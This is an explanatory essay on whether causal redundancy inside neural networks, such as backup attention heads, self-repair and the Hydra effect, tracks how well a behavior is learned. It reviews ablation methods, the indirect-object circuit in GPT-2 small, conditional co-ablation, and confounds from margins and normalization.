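# Does causal redundancy inside a model track how well-learned a behavior is?

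## What do "redundant" and "well-learned" mean inside a model?

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Training adjusts the numbers in that series, called weights, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. No engineer decides which weights will handle which task, so to learn how a trained network does something, researchers usually have to disable parts of it and see what changes. Some behaviors collapse when one small part is disabled, while others barely change. One possible reason is that several parallel pathways support a behavior that training has firmly established, while a marginal behavior depends on a single fragile pathway. If so, causal redundancy, meaning a behavior's ability to survive the loss of one pathway because another can produce it, would indicate how well the model had learned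 that behavior.

The hypothesis can be tested in two ways. Within one model, better-learned behaviors should be more redundant. Across checkpoints, the copies of a model that its developers save during training, a behavior's redundancy should rise as the model gets better at it. But "redundant" and "well-learned" each have several meanings, and for some pairs of meanings the hypothesis is true by arithmetic alone.

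### Components, pathways and circuits

A component is any part of a network that an experimenter can switch off separately, from a single neuron to a whole layer. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has a set of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a block of neurons that works on each position separately.

The residual stream connects the layers of a transformer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a running sum that each layer reads from and adds its result to. The heads within a layer do this in parallel. Whatever an early layer writes stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, so information can reach the output without passing through the layers in between. A pathway is one route through the model's components by which information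 from the input reaches the output. For a very simple transformer with a single attention layer, the paper multiplies out the whole computation into a sum with one term for every pathway. One pathway runs directly from input to output, and each head adds another.

Deeper networks have absurdly many pathways. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, counted them for residual networks, image classifiers that use the same additive trick. Block number $i$ in such a network computes

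$$y_i = y_{i-1} + f_i(y_{i-1}),$$

so the signal can go through the block's own transformation $f_i$ or skip past it. Two choices at each of $n$ blocks make $2^n$ pathways. When Veit and colleagues deleted single blocks from a trained network with 54 of them, most deletions made no noticeable difference. They did the same to VGG, an older design in which each layer feeds only the next, and the loss of any one layer reduced it to guessing.

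These pathways come from the network's architecture, so their number doesn't show that the network learned redundancy. An untrained network with 54 blocks has the same $2^{54}$ pathways and can't do anything useful with them. The hypothesis is about how many pathways can carry a given behavior after training.

A circuit is a subset of components and connections that reproduces a model's behavior on some task. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that this definition depends on the method, so a search that selects or scores connections differently may find a different circuit. Most such searches rely on ablation, which means removing or overwriting a component's output in a trained model, without changing the weights, to see what effect this has. The experimenter can replace the output with zeros, an average value, or the value the component takes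 on another input.

### Four kinds of redundancy

The most obvious kind of redundancy is a full copy, where either of two circuits could do the job alone. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for such copies in GPT-2, a small and much-studied language model. The model had to work out which of two people receives something, as in "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to". They searched for a circuit, then searched again with a penalty on every connection that the first circuit had used. Each circuit held about 4% of the model's connections and scored 100% with everything else switched off. Of all the connections in either circuit, only 4.1% belonged to both.

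In the same experiment, however, removing the first circuit and leaving the rest of the model running reduced accuracy to 46%, about what guessing between two names would give, even though more than 90% of the second circuit was still in place. This drop is partly by design, since the search favors circuits whose removal leaves the rest of the model unable to do the task. Still, it shows that a circuit that can do the task alone may not take over when another is removed, and only the ability to take over counts as causal redundancy.

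Redundancy can also come from many small contributions that add up. Suppose ten heads each add 1 point to the score of the right answer, and the best wrong answer scores 7.5. Any eight heads are enough for the right answer to win, but no single head comes close. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute NIST, calls this an "r out of n" system, one that works as long as at least r of its n parts do. Residual networks behave roughly this way. As Veit and colleagues deleted more and more blocks, errors rose smoothly.

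A silent backup does little in the intact model and matters only once another component is removed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model while it completed factual statements. In some cases, a later attention layer then added more to the score of the model's original answer than it had before, which made up part of the loss. Single attention heads that behave this way are called backup heads. The model was trained without dropout, the practice of switching off random units during training, so dropout can't explain this compensation. The closest engineering equivalent is NIST's standby model, in which a spare unit stays off until the main one fails. The match is loose because nothing in the network switches a backup on; later components simply compute different outputs when their inputs change.

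A model can also be redundant because it has spare parameters that do nothing. *Neural circuit function redundancy in brain disorders* (Mizusaki and O'Donnell, 2021) describes an equivalent in nervous systems, called "sloppiness", where some properties of a neural circuit can vary widely with little effect on its function. An artificial network full of idle weights will survive a lot of random damage because most of the damage hits those weights. It will look robust even if no behavior in it has a second pathway.

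Exact duplicates are probably rare inside a model. Biologists use "redundancy" for identical parts with identical functions and "degeneracy" for parts whose functions partly overlap, as explained in *Degeneracy*, a paper on robustness in living systems. Alternative pathways in language models look more like degeneracy. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) describes an experiment that spliced the early steps of one pathway onto the later steps of another. At least one hybrid restored the right answer for 35.4% of prompts in Llama 3.1 8B and 32.8% in Qwen3 8B. A single layer in the main pathway sometimes corresponded to several in the alternative. If redundancy tracks how well a behavior is learned, the facts with alternative pathways should be the ones the model has learned best.

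### Why parallel pathways help, and where the arithmetic fails

Let each component fail with probability 0.1. A chain of four, in which every link must work, survives with probability $0.9^4 = 0.656$. Now put three such chains side by side, with any one sufficient. The behavior fails only if all three chains fail together, so it survives with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.656)^3 = 0.959.$$

Failure drops from about one time in three to about one in twenty-five.

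Both formulas assume, as NIST states, that the parts fail independently of one another. In a real network, pathways don't fail independently because they share components, even if an experimenter ablates the components independently at random. If one shared component is added in front of all three chains, survival falls to $0.9 \times (1 - (1 - 0.729)^3) = 0.882$, and no number of extra chains can raise it above 0.9. Residual networks are an extreme case, since deleting one block removes half of all the pathways.

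The formula's assumptions also fail in a second way, because ablating one component changes the input to everything downstream. That change may disrupt later components, making the network more fragile than the formula implies, or it may activate a backup that was silent, making the network sturdier. Finding out how much damage a behavior will survive therefore requires ablating pathways together as well as one at a time, since counting them on a diagram is not enough.

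### Four senses of "well-learned"

People who call a behavior well-learned may mean that the model performs it correctly (accuracy), scores the right answer well above the alternatives (margin), was trained on many examples of it (exposure), or can apply the skill to new inputs (generalization). These properties usually occur together, which makes the single phrase convenient.

A model can also fit its training data perfectly without generalizing at all. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) describes training the same image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, once with the correct labels and once with random ones. Both times it reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures. On new pictures, it scored 85.75% after training on the correct labels and 9.78%, about chance, after training on the random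 ones. However, *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) reports that some memorized examples, ones the model gets right only because it trained on them, improve accuracy on test images that look similar. Anyone who claims that redundancy tracks how well-learned a behavior is therefore has to say whether they expect a lot of redundancy or very little when a model has memorized a random label.

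A subtler problem is that a large margin can let a behavior survive cuts without any redundancy. The margin is the gap between the model's score for its chosen answer and its score for the best rival. In the example with ten heads, the margin is 2.5 points and the model can lose two heads. With a margin of 5.5, it could lose five. This is just subtraction, so it would hold in any network, however it was trained. If a single cut lowers the right answer's score by 3 points, an answer that led by 8 still wins and one that led by 2 loses, even if neither has a second pathway.

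An experiment in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows how easily this can mislead. Yavuz gave three small language models two-step questions, such as a *Lion King* question whose intermediate answer is Simba and whose final answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and overwrote them with the values they take when the model answers only the first step. In most cases the model then preferred the intermediate answer. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. Overwriting all 12 had flipped the answer in 28 cases. In 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4, two non-overlapping subsets each flipped the answer, compared with only 4 of the 13 cases with larger margins.

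This comparison counts neither for nor against the hypothesis, even though the less confident answers look more redundant, which is the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts. Non-overlapping subsets of this sort are separate ways to break an answer, not separate ways to produce it. A single chain of four links can likewise be broken in four places, but that doesn't make it redundant. A small margin also takes less overwriting to overcome, so margin alone could produce the whole pattern. Yavuz calls the comparison exploratory and chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at one model's results.

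A search can find a larger circuit for material a model has seen less often even if the model doesn't handle that material more redundantly, because the number of connections in a circuit doesn't measure the number of pathways. Makou and colleagues had five models copy repeated sequences of tokens, the word-like units in which language models handle text, and searched for circuits separately with rare and common tokens. The circuits for rare tokens were systematically larger. Yet connections found for one frequency range also helped on the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core common to most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. The extra connections were largely a by-product of the search.

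### What would count for and against the hypothesis

The hypothesis combines ideas from research on ablation, circuits, memorization, pruning and the course of training. Most of that research addressed other questions, and no known study tests the whole hypothesis. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) comes nearest to stating it. It reports that ablating single heads can reveal which heads make up a circuit soon after a language model acquires an ability, but that the same ablations no longer do so at late checkpoints. It proposes that the circuit has spread into redundant copies, though a growing margin or a shift toward many small contributions would have the same effect.

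*Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex* (2026) offers a parallel from neuroscience, but it measures overlapping information, not causal redundancy. Two neurons can carry the same information while the behavior depends on only one of them, so the finding is an analogy and doesn't test whether causal redundancy tracks how well-learned a behavior is.

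Redundancy can track how well a model has learned a behavior only if it varies from one behavior to another. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), the philosophers Queloz and Beckmann draw on a wide range of experiments to argue that language models contain many parallel mechanisms, with several combinations sufficient for a task and none of them indispensable. There is some evidence that this isn't equally true of every behavior. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a search in four models for the circuit that handles animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things. After removing that circuit, the researchers ran the same search on what remained and recovered almost nothing. They acknowledge that the search could have missed a backup spread thinly over many connections. Even so, animacy is a fairly central concept for a language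 model, and a well-learned behavior with no compact backup would be hard to explain if redundancy tracks learning.

Damage from ablation also needs to be compared against a control. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. For circuits made of attention heads and whole neuron blocks, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy about as much as ablating the circuit for a different task. So when a behavior fails after an ablation, the ablation may have removed components that other tasks also use.

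To support the hypothesis, researchers would therefore have to compare behaviors with equal margins and show that the better-learned ones more often survive the loss of their main pathway. They would then have to cut the second pathway as well and show that the behavior fails. Over checkpoints, the second pathway should appear after the model can already do the task. Whether such a behavior is also entrenched, meaning hard to remove by further training, is a separate question.

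The hypothesis would be doubtful if the link disappeared once margins were equal, or if behaviors that a model performs almost perfectly repeatedly depended on a single component. For anyone who defines "well-learned" as generalizing, it would also fail if memorized exceptions like the mislabeled frog had as many working pathways as the patterns that generalize.

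## How can redundancy be measured?

To find redundancy, an experimenter has to ablate components together and compare the joint damage with the damage from ablating each one alone. Ablating one component at a time is the simplest way to study a trained network, but it can't detect a perfect backup. If two heads can each do a job alone, ablating either one changes nothing, so both look like heads that have nothing to do with the task.

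### Comparing joint damage with the sum

Suppose that losing both of two components, A and B, destroys a behavior completely, which counts as damage of 1. The components could be related in at least three ways.

| How A and B are related | Remove A | Remove B | Sum | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither is enough alone | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Their contributions add | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

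Removing both components does the same damage in every row, so joint damage is informative only when compared with the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. If joint damage is greater than the sum, the components were probably covering for each other. If it is smaller, they are probably steps in the same chain, because removing one step already breaks the chain. Saturation can also push joint damage below the sum, since a behavior that has already failed completely can't get any worse.

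In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call these relationships OR, AND and ADDER gates. They tested them in GPT-2 small by removing one or two of the connections into the same component. At OR gates, removing one connection barely changed the model's output. Removing two was hardly worse than removing one at AND gates, but clearly worse at ADDER gates. The connections into an OR gate came almost entirely from heads with the same function, as one would expect of backups.

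They had sorted the connections beforehand by intervening in two directions. An experimenter can run a normal prompt and remove a connection's normal value by overwriting it with the value from an altered prompt that has a different answer. The experimenter can also run the altered prompt and restore the connection's normal value. If either of two components is enough to produce the behavior, removing one has no effect, but restoring one brings the behavior back. If both are needed, removing one breaks the behavior, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back. A component that matters when restored but not when removed is therefore a candidate for redundancy, and experimenters can find it without testing every pair.

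Counting OR connections doesn't give a usable measure of redundancy, because the proportion that Chen and colleagues found depended heavily on the search method. One method returned roughly equal numbers of all three connection types, while another returned mostly ADDER connections from the same model.

Testing pairs isn't always enough either. If any one of three components can do the job, removing any two doesn't change the behavior. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which makes 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, so researchers soon need some idea of which combinations to test.

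The table also assumes that damage is measured on a scale where contributions add, such as the score of the right answer. Counting wrong answers breaks this assumption. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 points and two components contribute 3 points each to that lead. Without one of them the answer still leads by 2, and without both it trails by 1. Counted in wrong answers, the damage is 0 for removing either component and 1 for removing both, which matches the first row of the table even though the contributions add.

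### The Geneformer ablations

At least one study has interpreted the comparison the opposite way. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) examined Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in about 100 million single cells. The components were features from sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activity into thousands of parts, each meant to represent one thing. Many of Geneformer's features correspond to a biological process, such as cell division.

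Kendiukhov chose eight sets of three related features, ablated them singly, in pairs and all together, and measured the effect on features in the model's last layer. The study defines its redundancy ratio as

$$R_{ABC} = \frac{|d_{ABC}|}{|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|},$$

where each $d$ is the change in a last-layer feature's activity, divided by how much that activity varies. The ratio was about 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triples from the same biological pathway. Kendiukhov concludes that redundancy deepens as more features are involved.

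But this ratio divides the joint damage by the sum of the individual damages, so a value below 1 means the joint damage was less than the sum. In the two-component table, the ratio would be infinite for perfect backups, 1 for an additive pair, and 0.5 for two links in a chain. It would be 0.33 for a chain of three. The results for Geneformer fall between a chain and simple addition. Joint damage exceeded the sum in only 7 of 5,000 measurements, so there is almost no sign of features acting as backups for one another.

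The choice of features also made chains likely. Each set took one feature from each of layers 0, 5 and 11, all with the same or related labels, so the earlier features could feed the later ones. A companion paper, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026), describes such a chain. Ablating a DNA-damage feature in layer 0 weakened another DNA-damage feature in layer 5, and ablating that one weakened a cell-division feature in layer 17. About 80% of the significant effects in Geneformer's main experiment were reductions like these. Kendiukhov interprets them there as evidence that features carry necessary rather than redundant information, which fits the ablation results better.

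Saturation may also have contributed, because a last-layer feature whose activity is already zero can't lose any more. The features could still carry overlapping information, as the macaque neurons did, but overlapping information isn't causal redundancy. I would therefore count these ablations as evidence of shared chains or saturation, not as support for the hypothesis.

### The indirect object circuit and its backups

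The best-documented backups in a language model are in a circuit that Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). The circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI), the earlier task in which the model has to name Mary as the person who gets a drink from John. Over 100,000 such prompts, the model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average margin of 3.56.

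The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. Some detect that John's name appears twice. Others, called S-inhibition heads, carry that information to the end of the sentence and steer later heads away from John. Three name-mover heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head), then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Removing all three name movers reduced the margin by only 5%, though it should have ruined the model's performance. Wang and colleagues then searched for heads that were now influencing the output directly, and labeled the eight strongest "backup name movers". Four of these closely resemble name movers, two copy both names equally, one copies John from the first mention, and one seems to track the subjects of clauses.

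Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, compared joint and summed damage for these heads. On their prompts, the intact margin was 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of single damages | Joint damage | Joint ÷ sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 | 1.9 |

Removing either group alone reduced the margin only slightly, but removing both cut it in half. For random sets of the same size, the joint reduction was roughly the sum of the individual reductions. The two groups therefore show causal redundancy, though it is weaker than in the two-component table. With all 11 heads removed, the model still preferred the right name on 71% of prompts, so other components must also support the behavior.

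About half of the recovery also came from heads outside the labeled backup group. Gong and colleagues measured how much each group of heads directly contributed to the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Removing the name movers took away 2.52 points. The contribution of the eight backups then rose from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of 1.11, and that of the remaining 133 heads rose from −0.77 to +0.39, a slightly larger gain.

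Some of those heads normally push toward the wrong name. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) found that one of them, head 10.7, starts to help once the name movers are gone. Such heads complicate the comparison between joint damage and the sum. Removing 10.7 raises the margin by 1.25 in the intact model, but by only 0.62 after S-inhibition head 8.6 is removed. Joint damage is therefore 0.63 above the sum, even though neither head is a backup for the other, because removing 8.6 makes 10.7 less harmful. Joint damage above the sum is thus not enough to call a head a backup. Researchers also need to see that removing the head does more damage to the behavior once the other head is gone.

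The opposite error is also possible. Removing all 144 heads lowered the margin by 3.68, while removing only the 26 in the circuit lowered it by 4.75. The other 118 heads raise the margin while the circuit is working but push toward the wrong name without it, so removing them too restores some of the margin. Joint damage here is far below the sum, but a chain isn't the main reason.

The comparison works as expected, though, when the connections between heads are already known. Vaidyanathan and colleagues paired each S-inhibition head with each of the heads that supply it with information about the repeated name. In all 36 pairs, the joint damage was less than the sum of the individual damages, as it should be when one head depends on the other's output.

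The results for the backups are less consistent. Three of the four that resemble name movers mattered about equally whether or not the name movers were present. Head 10.2, in contrast, behaved like a real backup, since the damage from removing it rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were absent. "Eight backups" is therefore a useful label for the group, but not a count of spare pathways.

### Conditional co-ablation

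Wang and colleagues found the backups by studying one circuit closely. Gong and colleagues developed conditional co-ablation (CoAx) to search for them automatically. The experimenter must supply a primary set $S$, here the three name movers. CoAx then ranks the other 141 heads by how much more each matters when the primary set is removed.

1. Run the intact model on 96 prompts and record its scores for every possible next token, $z_0$.
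2. Remove one head, $u$, and record the change, $\delta_u = z_0 - z_u$. Put the head back and repeat this for every other candidate.
3. Remove the whole primary set and record the new scores, $z_S$.
4. With the primary set still missing, remove $u$ as well and record the further change, $\delta_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S \cup u}$.
5. Subtract the size of the first change from the size of the second:

$$\text{CoAx}(u) = E(\delta_{u|S}) - E(\delta_u).$$

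The function $E$ measures the size of a change across the whole vocabulary:

$$E(v) = \sum_i p_i (v_i - \bar{v})^2,$$

averaged over the prompts. Here $p_i$ is the probability that the intact model gives to token $i$, $v_i$ is the change in that token's score, and $\bar{v}$ is the average change, weighted by the same probabilities. The average has to come out because raising every score by the same amount leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Since $E$ squares the changes, it ignores their direction. A head that becomes more harmful without the primary set can score as highly as one that becomes more helpful.

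Because of the final subtraction, a head that matters equally in both conditions has a CoAx score of zero, even though its $E(\delta_{u|S})$ is large.

The change in a head's effect also has an exact interpretation. Call the joint damage from two components minus the sum of their separate damages their interaction, $I$. In the two-component table it is 1 for backups, −1 for a chain and 0 for contributions that add. If the primary set has two members, $s$ and $t$, then

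$$\delta_{u|S} = \delta_u + I_{us} + I_{ut} + I_{ust},$$

where $I_{ust}$ is whatever part of the three-way effect the single components and pairs don't explain. Suppose any one of the three components can do the job. Removing $u$ alone does nothing, so $\delta_u = 0$, and neither pair has any interaction. All of the damage is in the last term, which equals 1. An experimenter who tested only pairs would find nothing, whereas removing $s$ and $t$ first reveals that $u$ was a backup.

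CoAx measures the total of these terms without estimating each one. This saves compute, but terms with opposite signs can cancel. In the IOI circuit, a version that used only the pairwise terms did almost as well as the full method, so the higher-order terms seem to matter little there.

### Why a silent backup is invisible in the intact model

Gong and colleagues also prove that some backups can't be found from the usual measurements on an intact model. A simplified version of their example uses a primary pathway $q$, which is 1 when present and 0 when removed, and a backup $b$, which is also 1 when present. Let the score of the right answer be

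$$\text{score} = \text{base} + w\,[q + (1 - q)\,b].$$

While $q = 1$, the term with $b$ disappears, so removing or slightly adjusting the backup doesn't change the score. The same is true of a head $n$ that has the same activations as $b$ but no connection to the answer. Any metric built only from activations, gradients (the effect of a slight adjustment) and the effect of removal must therefore treat $b$ and $n$ alike. Once the primary pathway is gone, $q = 0$, and removing $b$ lowers the score by the full $w$, while removing $n$ still has no effect.

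The proof covers only measurements of that kind, made on one component at a time. Other information from the intact model can still help. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely their activity correlated with that of the name movers, they recovered the labeled backups almost as well as with CoAx. But heads can be active together without being able to replace each other, so candidates found this way still have to be tested by ablation.

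### How well CoAx works

Gong and colleagues scored each ranking by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing gives 0.5. CoAx reached 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best standard score from the intact model and 0.603 for single ablation. Measuring effects only after removing the name movers, without the subtraction, gave 0.758. Despite CoAx's high AUC, only four of the eight labeled backups were among its top eight heads.

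In a more demanding test, Gong and colleagues used other heads as the primary set in place of the name movers. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they picked the 16 most similar to the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and overall change to the output. The average AUC with these sets was about 0.40. The result therefore depends on which heads are missing, and disrupting the model by a similar amount isn't enough to reveal the backups.

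They also checked whether the heads that CoAx selected contribute to the recovery. After removing the name movers, they held the top eight heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that these heads could not respond to the removal. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with an average of 0.27 for eight random heads.

The original labels could favor CoAx because they came from a similar experiment, in which Wang and colleagues removed the name movers and looked for heads that took over. Gong and colleagues therefore assembled a second set of five quiet heads, chosen by their attention patterns and small direct contributions, without removing any heads. CoAx recovered this set with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

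The evidence outside this circuit is much weaker. Gong and colleagues tried 12 combinations of prompt type and primary set in GPT-2 small, and compared each head's CoAx score with how much of the recovery it accounted for. The rank correlation averaged only 0.12, though it was positive in 11 of the 12 combinations. For now, CoAx is convincing as a way to find backups for the name movers, but less convincing as a way to find backups in general.

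To compare a well-learned behavior with a marginal one, a researcher would first have to identify the main pathway for each. If one pathway were identified less completely than the other, its missing parts could look like backups. Gong and colleagues found that CoAx still recovered the labeled heads when they supplied only one or two of the three name movers, but adding four unrelated heads to the correct set reduced the AUC to 0.74.

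### How a large margin can look like redundancy

CoAx ranks heads, but testing the hypothesis requires a measure of how redundant a whole behavior is. The number of components that an experimenter can remove before the model's answer changes is an imperfect measure, because it can rise without any increase in redundancy. It grows with the margin, as the earlier example with ten heads showed, and stronger contributions alone can increase the margin.

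Suppose ten components each add 1 point to the right answer's score, and the best competing answer scores 2. The right answer starts at 10, ties after eight removals, and falls behind after the ninth. If each component adds only 0.3 points, the right answer starts at 3 and falls behind after the fourth removal, when its score drops to 1.8. The number of removals needed to change the answer differs, even though both behaviors have ten equal contributions in parallel and no silent backup.

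Better-learned behaviors tend to have larger margins, so this arithmetic could produce the predicted link between learning and redundancy even without any difference in structure. The same concern applies to the flip counts for mislabeled images discussed later.

Comparing joint damage with the sum of the single damages is a better control than dividing damage by the starting margin. In the example, removing four components together lowers the margin by 4 points in the first case and 1.2 in the second, exactly the sum of the single damages each time. The ratio of joint damage to that sum is 1 in both cases, which correctly shows that they have the same structure. Dividing by the starting margins of 8 and 1 still makes the cases look different, with a single removal lowering the margin by 12.5% in the first and 30% in the second.

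That ratio becomes unstable when the single damages are close to zero, as they are for good backups. Dividing the excess damage by the joint damage avoids this:

$$\frac{\text{joint} - \text{sum}}{\text{joint}}.$$

The result is 1 for a pair of perfect backups, 0 for contributions that add, and −1 for a chain of two. For the name movers and their backups together, it is $(1.30 - 0.67)/1.30$, or about 0.48. Multiplying every contribution by the same number does not change the measure. Using it still requires choosing sensible components and checking for heads that work against the behavior.

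The other control, comparing behaviors with equal margins, is easier to apply to many examples, but it hides part of the effect the researchers are looking for if training increases the margin by building extra pathways. A difference that disappears after matching therefore counts against the hypothesis, but not decisively. Using both controls would help separate the two explanations.

### What should replace a missing component?

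The measured effect of removing a component can depend on what replaces its output. Suppose an attention head contributes 5 points to the right answer on one prompt, averages 4 points across many prompts, and contributes −2 on another prompt where it favors a different name. If everything else stays the same, replacing its output on the first prompt with zero lowers the right answer's score by 5 points. Using the average lowers it by 1, and using the output from the other prompt lowers it by 7.

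Zero ablation is simple, but later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant. Setting the output to zero then removes more than the information about the current prompt, and may put the model into a state it never enters on real text. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

Wang and colleagues used mean ablation instead, which removes what varies between the reference prompts and keeps what they have in common. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so averaging over IOI prompts would preserve the information that a name was repeated. They therefore averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, in which nothing marks one name as the right answer.

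Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt. The component really produces this replacement, but it brings in information from the other prompt and may clash with the rest of the computation. The choice of prompt matters here too. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues took replacements from sentences with three unrelated names, head 5.5, which helps detect the repeated name, ranked second in importance among the 144 heads. When they swapped Mary and John instead, it dropped out of the top 26, because the swapped sentence still repeats a name and so preserves much of what the head detects.

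Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, Gong and colleagues mainly used zero ablation, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues took outputs from individual prompts. These differences may help explain why the backups look less uniform in one study than in another. Removing the three name movers reduced the margin by 5% with mean ablation and 11% with zero ablation, although the two experiments used different prompts.

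Rankings can be more stable across ablation methods than the size of the damage. Gong and colleagues repeated their search for the name movers' backups with zero, mean and resample ablation, and with random values drawn to match each head's usual range. The AUC stayed between 0.941 and 0.974. This suggests that the search works similarly well with any of these methods, but it doesn't guarantee that every method would rank two behaviors' redundancy in the same order.

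Mean ablation could even create a false link between redundancy and learning. A behavior that the model uses in almost every sentence, such as basic grammar, is hard to exclude from the reference prompts, so the average output may preserve much of what supports it. The behavior would then survive ablation better than a rare fact, which is easy to exclude, even if each depended on a single pathway. A fair comparison would use reference prompts that lack both behaviors, or check that the difference remains with another way of replacing the components' outputs.

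## When a damaged model compensates, has it used a spare pathway?

When an experimenter ablates part of a language model, later components often change their outputs in ways that partly compensate for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. A spare pathway, in which a later component starts doing the missing component's work, is only one possible cause. A later component that was lowering the answer's score may also lower it less, because there is less to suppress. Or the normalization step, which rescales the residual stream before the model computes its scores, may enlarge whatever is left. The final score alone doesn't show which of these happened.

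### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues measured compensation by comparing a layer's direct and total effects on the score of the model's top answer. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to that score, with every other layer's output held fixed. The total effect is how much the score changes when they ablate the layer and let all the later layers respond. If later layers depend on the ablated one, the total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect. They tested Chinchilla 7B on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. The total effect was smaller than the direct effect on most prompts and in most layers.

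To find out why, McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer at a time, replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts, and recorded the direct effect of every later layer before and after. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed, which looks like layer 20 taking over. But the later blocks of neurons changed too. In the intact model, many of these blocks lower the score of the top answer, which the paper calls "erasure". They lowered it less once the attention layer promoting that answer was ablated.

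Reduced erasure can make it look as if a spare pathway replaced a damaged component when none did. Suppose an attention layer adds 10 points to an answer's score and later neurons subtract 4 in response. Ablating the layer removes the 10 points, but the neurons then stop subtracting, so the score falls by only 6. This drop is 4 points smaller than the layer's direct effect, which looks like compensation, but the layer's net contribution was only 6 points, and the model lost all of it.

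At middle layers, where compensation was strongest, takeover and reduced erasure together restored about 70% of the lost score, so takeover alone restored less, by an amount that depends on depth. When an early layer was ablated, changes in later attention layers contributed more than changes in the neurons. By layer 22 of 32, the neurons contributed more, and at layer 23 nearly all of the response was reduced erasure. Compensation also followed the direct effect most closely at layer 23, where the direct effect explained 92% of the variance, so the most regular compensation in the study involved almost no takeover.

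In their conclusion, McGrath and colleagues remark that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation. Their remark is about components, while the hypothesis is about behaviors. A layer counts as important on a prompt if its direct effect is large, and compensation grew roughly in proportion to the direct effect. If compensation restores 70% of the direct effect, it restores 7 points for a layer that adds 10 and 0.7 for a layer that adds 1. Ablating the more important layer still does more damage, 3 points compared with 0.3.

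The study also didn't compare facts the model had learned well with facts it had barely learned. Such a comparison could easily mislead, because layers probably have larger direct effects on confident answers. Those answers would then show more compensation in absolute terms even if the restored fraction were the same for every fact. To test the hypothesis, researchers would need to compare restored fractions and exclude the part due to reduced erasure.

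### Self-repair in ordinary text

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for the same effect in single attention heads and on ordinary text. They tested several model families, including GPT-2, Llama and Pythia (open models built for research). They define self-repair as the change in the correct next token's score minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If ablation removes a head's direct effect of 0.5 points but lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

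In every model, for many heads in the later layers, the components after the ablated head made up part of the loss on average. The amount varied enormously from token to token. Sometimes the correct token's score rose after the ablation, and for some heads the direct effect was not clearly related to the damage from ablating them. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

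One of the causes they identified involves no response from any head or neuron. Self-repair appeared even for heads in the last layer of Pythia models, where no later head or neuron exists to take over. What remains is normalization. Before computing its scores, the model divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that reflects the stream's overall size. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$, and everything left in the stream counts for more. The change in the correct token's score is

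$$\Delta\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct}.$$

Suppose the correct token scores 15, the head contributes 0.5 of that, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, and the 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat the number as a rough indication. The amount of offset depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, zero ablation shrank the residual stream on all of the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest, while resample ablation shrank it on about 91% of them. Measured self-repair in the same model may therefore be higher with zero ablation than with resample ablation.

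Rescaling matters less for experiments that record whether the answer changed. Apart from constant terms, it multiplies every token's score by the same factor, so it can change the gaps between scores but can't restore an answer that has lost the top score.

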